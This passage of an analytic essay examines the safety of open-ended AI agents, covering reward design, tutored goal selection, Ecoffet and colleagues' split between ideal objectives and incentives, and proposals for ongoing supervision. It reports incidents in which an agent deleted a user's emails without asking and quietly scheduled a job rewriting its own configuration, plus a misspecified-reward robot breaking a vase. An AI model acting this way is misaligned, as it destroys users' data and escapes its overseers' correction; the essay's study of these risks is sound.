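This suggests that we can be more confident in using language models to draft a reward than in relying on them to make it hold up under training. Economists suggest weaker incentives when only part of a job can be measured, because strong incentives for that part draw effort away from the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the case for paying teachers a fixed salary, since rewarding them for test scores would encourage teaching to the test. Similarly, a designer could give the robot little or no extra reward for moving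 boxes faster, so that it gains less by taking the path through the vase.

### Whether people can steer what the system invents

Researchers also disagree about the goals themselves. Sigaud and colleagues want people to teach autotelic agents much as they teach children, by influencing which goals the agents can represent and which they choose to practise. They describe an experiment with GANGSTR, an agent that learns to arrange five blocks. The researchers varied how often a tutor suggested goals just beyond what the agent could already do, from no episodes to all of them, and found that a moderate share worked best.

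That result supports mixing teaching with free exploration, but it provides little evidence about teaching values. The tutor was a program with a complete map of the possible arrangements, and the agent always pursued the goals the tutor suggested. Sigaud and colleagues mostly write about meeting users' expectations. One of the unsolved problems they list is how an agent could learn whether a subtle signal, such as a person's attitude, expresses approval or disapproval. An agent that misread such signals could learn the wrong lesson even from a patient teacher.

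Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, see a basic tension between creativity and control. They distinguish three things that can come apart:

- the *ideal objective*, which is what the designer hopes for
- the *explicit incentives*, which are what the search process actually rewards
- the *agent incentives*, which are what the resulting agents pursue.

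For an agent like LMA3, the ideal objective might be a set of skills that people find useful. The explicit incentives are the judge's verdicts and any measure of learning progress. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers usually try to express the ideal objective directly in the explicit incentives, whereas in an open-ended system the incentives are closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to good results. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer's role to regulating an economy.

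Ecoffet and colleagues give examples of both success and failure from biology. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and others bred tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can shape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But the cane toads released in Australia damaged its ecosystems without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The researchers say that they have few confident recommendations and that the tension may or may not have a solution.

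*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable and that guidance which works at one stage can stop working later. It cites reports about OpenClaw, a software agent. In one, the agent began deleting a user's emails after the instruction to ask first had dropped out of its working memory. In another, it scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. These incidents show that an instruction can lose its effect over time, but they are weaker evidence about open-endedness, since any agent with a limited memory could lose an instruction.

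The argument for unpredictability also depends on how Sheth and colleagues define an open-ended system. They require its products to become harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, but easier to predict for one who has seen more of them. The definition therefore counts against approving a system once and leaving it alone, but not against supervision that continues as the system changes.

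Goals written in sentences make such supervision easier in one respect. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search can find good results without ever trying dangerous ones. A person or a model can read a goal sentence and reject it before the agent practises it, which is impossible with behaviour that simply evolves. However, they can't tell from the sentence how the agent will pursue a harmless goal, or whether it will break a vase that the goal doesn't mention.

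Ecoffet and colleagues also propose an experiment that would help settle how much control people have. Researchers would run an open-ended system for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices to see how far they drift apart. If the goals were written in ordinary language, researchers could also change one sentence of the goal generator's prompt in half of the copies. The sentence would be steering the system if those copies differed from the rest in the intended way, and by more than copies with the same prompt differed from each other. Klissarov and colleagues made a more limited comparison of this kind when they tested two prompts for Motif in one game with a fixed set of tasks.
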